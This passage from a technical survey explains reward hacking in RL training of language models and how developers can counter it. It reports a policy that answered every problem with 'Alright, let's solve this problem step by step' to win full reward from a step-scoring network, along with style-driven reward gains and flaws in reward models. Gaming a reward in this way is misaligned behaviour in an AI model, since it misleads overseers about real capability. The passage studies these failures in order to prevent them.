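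$$A_i = \frac{P_i - \text{mean}(P)}{\text{std}(P)}$$

This lets the policy learn from problems where every rollout fails, but on those problems it learns only from the step checks, however small their weight.

The risk is greater when a neural network scores the steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 competition problems, with such a network as its only source of reward. With the Skywork network, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen network, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen network scores a solution by its worst step, and this sentence contains no wrong step.

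The team reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, to find out what Skywork was rewarding. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The original policy had averaged 0.246, so style explains 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for this to be evidence of better mathematics.

The policy could solve almost none of these problems, so the reward had little real skill to strengthen. The experiment shows how far reward can rise without skill, but a policy that could often solve the problems might have behaved differently. It also shows that testing a scorer in advance can miss weaknesses. The team had searched for strings that would raise the Qwen network's scores on flawed solutions and found none that worked well, yet the policy learned to exploit the network within 100 steps of ordinary training.

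Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with outcome checks. One method that Gupta and Joshi describe uses a step scorer only when every rollout fails, which can help with problems that are too hard for the policy. It avoided the hacking that occurred when the scorer supplied the whole reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, a method for code that instead rewards reasoning only if the program runs successfully, so it never rewards convincing steps towards a wrong answer.

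### Limits on how far the policy can move

A KL penalty needs no labels, but it limits improvements as well as errors. If the KL divergence from the reference model is $K$, the share of accepted errors and the share of correct outputs can each have changed by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. Guaranteeing that accepted errors rise by no more than 10 percentage points therefore requires a $K$ of at most 0.02, which also prevents correct outputs from rising by more than 10 points. For a policy that starts with a 70% pass rate, Moya and colleagues' formula gives this guarantee if the penalty's coefficient is at least 15, whereas *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04.

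In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose measuring distance with the chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it penalises formerly rare behaviour much more heavily. The policy in the earlier example, which produced once-in-a-billion outputs 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

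They prove that, if $r$ is the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under the starting policy,

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the starting policy. The invented policy from the section on rising rewards, with 30% correct outputs and 10% accepted errors, has a correlation of about 0.80. Suppose its pass rate doubles to 80% while three-quarters of the accepted outputs remain correct. The divergence is then 0.67, and the formula guarantees that correctness rises by at least 19 points. (It actually rises by 30.) If the same pass rate comes from 20% correct outputs and 60% errors, the divergence is 2.8 and the formula allows a loss of about 10 points, which is what happens.

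Calculating $r$ requires knowing the true reward for at least some outputs, so this method also benefits from labels. The bound may also be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing.

The second change is to compare the situations that a policy brings about, as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes any single action, but eventually produces very different blood-sugar levels. These are median true rewards from five runs, where higher is better and the glucose figures are in thousands:

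| Penalty | Chat model | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL, actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared, actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared, situations and actions | Same as actions alone | −47.6 |

For a chat model that gives a single answer, comparing situations adds nothing, and the two penalties performed about equally well. The large gain came in a task with many steps, which suggests that the method could help with language-model agents, but the experiments did not include any. Comparing situations is also harder because a second network has to estimate the divergence. The results use the best strength of each penalty, which a developer could not identify without the true reward, although chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

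The simplest limit is to stop training early, but the developer has to know when. Wang and colleagues list warning signs for learned reward models, such as growing uncertainty in the scores and outputs that differ sharply from the reward model's training data. A pass-or-fail check gives no such measure of uncertainty, so developers who use one need audits or separate tests instead.

### Returning human judgment to the reward

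A developer can add a reward model's score to an outcome reward to encourage qualities that the check does not measure, but this also introduces the reward model's mistakes. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one that gamed the reward. The models' average rates of scoring the good answer higher ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. One model did so in only 21% of pairs where the bad answer had just dropped its expressions of uncertainty, so training with it would favour overconfidence. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack.

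Giving the preference score a small weight is only a partial defence because, as with step rewards, GRPO restores its full effect in any group where all the rollouts pass or all fail. Ignoring the score when an output fails the check would at least stop the policy from earning reward for failed outputs with high preference scores. DeepSeek limited the policy's exposure to preference rewards by using them only near the end of training.

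Expert reviewers can notice faults that nobody specified, as maintainers did in METR's study when they reviewed code that had passed its tests. But reviewers may miss a rare failure, or something the agent did outside the files they read. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites evidence that human-feedback training can make models more persuasive, which leads people to accept wrong answers more often. A reviewer who runs the code or looks up the source is harder to persuade than one who only reads the explanation.

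Adding more AI judges is a poor substitute for independent review. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. Developers can also retrain the judge as the policy changes, but Wang and colleagues warn that judge and policy may then develop the same blind spots. They conclude that retraining still needs human preference data from outside the loop.

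### Code, open-ended answers and markets

Developers have the most options for repairing rewards on coding tasks, because they can run attacks, hidden tests and candidate fixes automatically. Audits are also practical, since programmers can usually tell whether a patch is wrong.

Open-ended answers have no such test, so much depends on the rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics that people or models wrote without reference answers, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with reference answers. Audits can still find specific faults, such as an invented drug interaction. In another study they describe, an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six training runs in which the policy had hacked its reward. Step checks can confirm that a quotation in an essay exists, but not whether the essay shows good judgment.

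Markets are the hardest case for the audit correction, which needs someone to label each output right or wrong. The return cannot serve as the label because luck affects it too much. Longer tests, on later dates and in other markets, reduce the effect of luck but do not show which individual decisions were sound.

Reviewers can instead label the reasoning or the conduct. Trade-R1's repaired rewards used a language-model judge to assess reasoning, and Byrd's recogniser flagged suspected spoofing, but a policy can learn to satisfy either one. Human audits of the same decisions would help detect this. Limiting the policy's drift from its starting point would help only if the starting policy already traded acceptably. Reviewers should also judge each decision before its return is known, because a profit can make a careless trade look wise, and the label would then again reflect luck.
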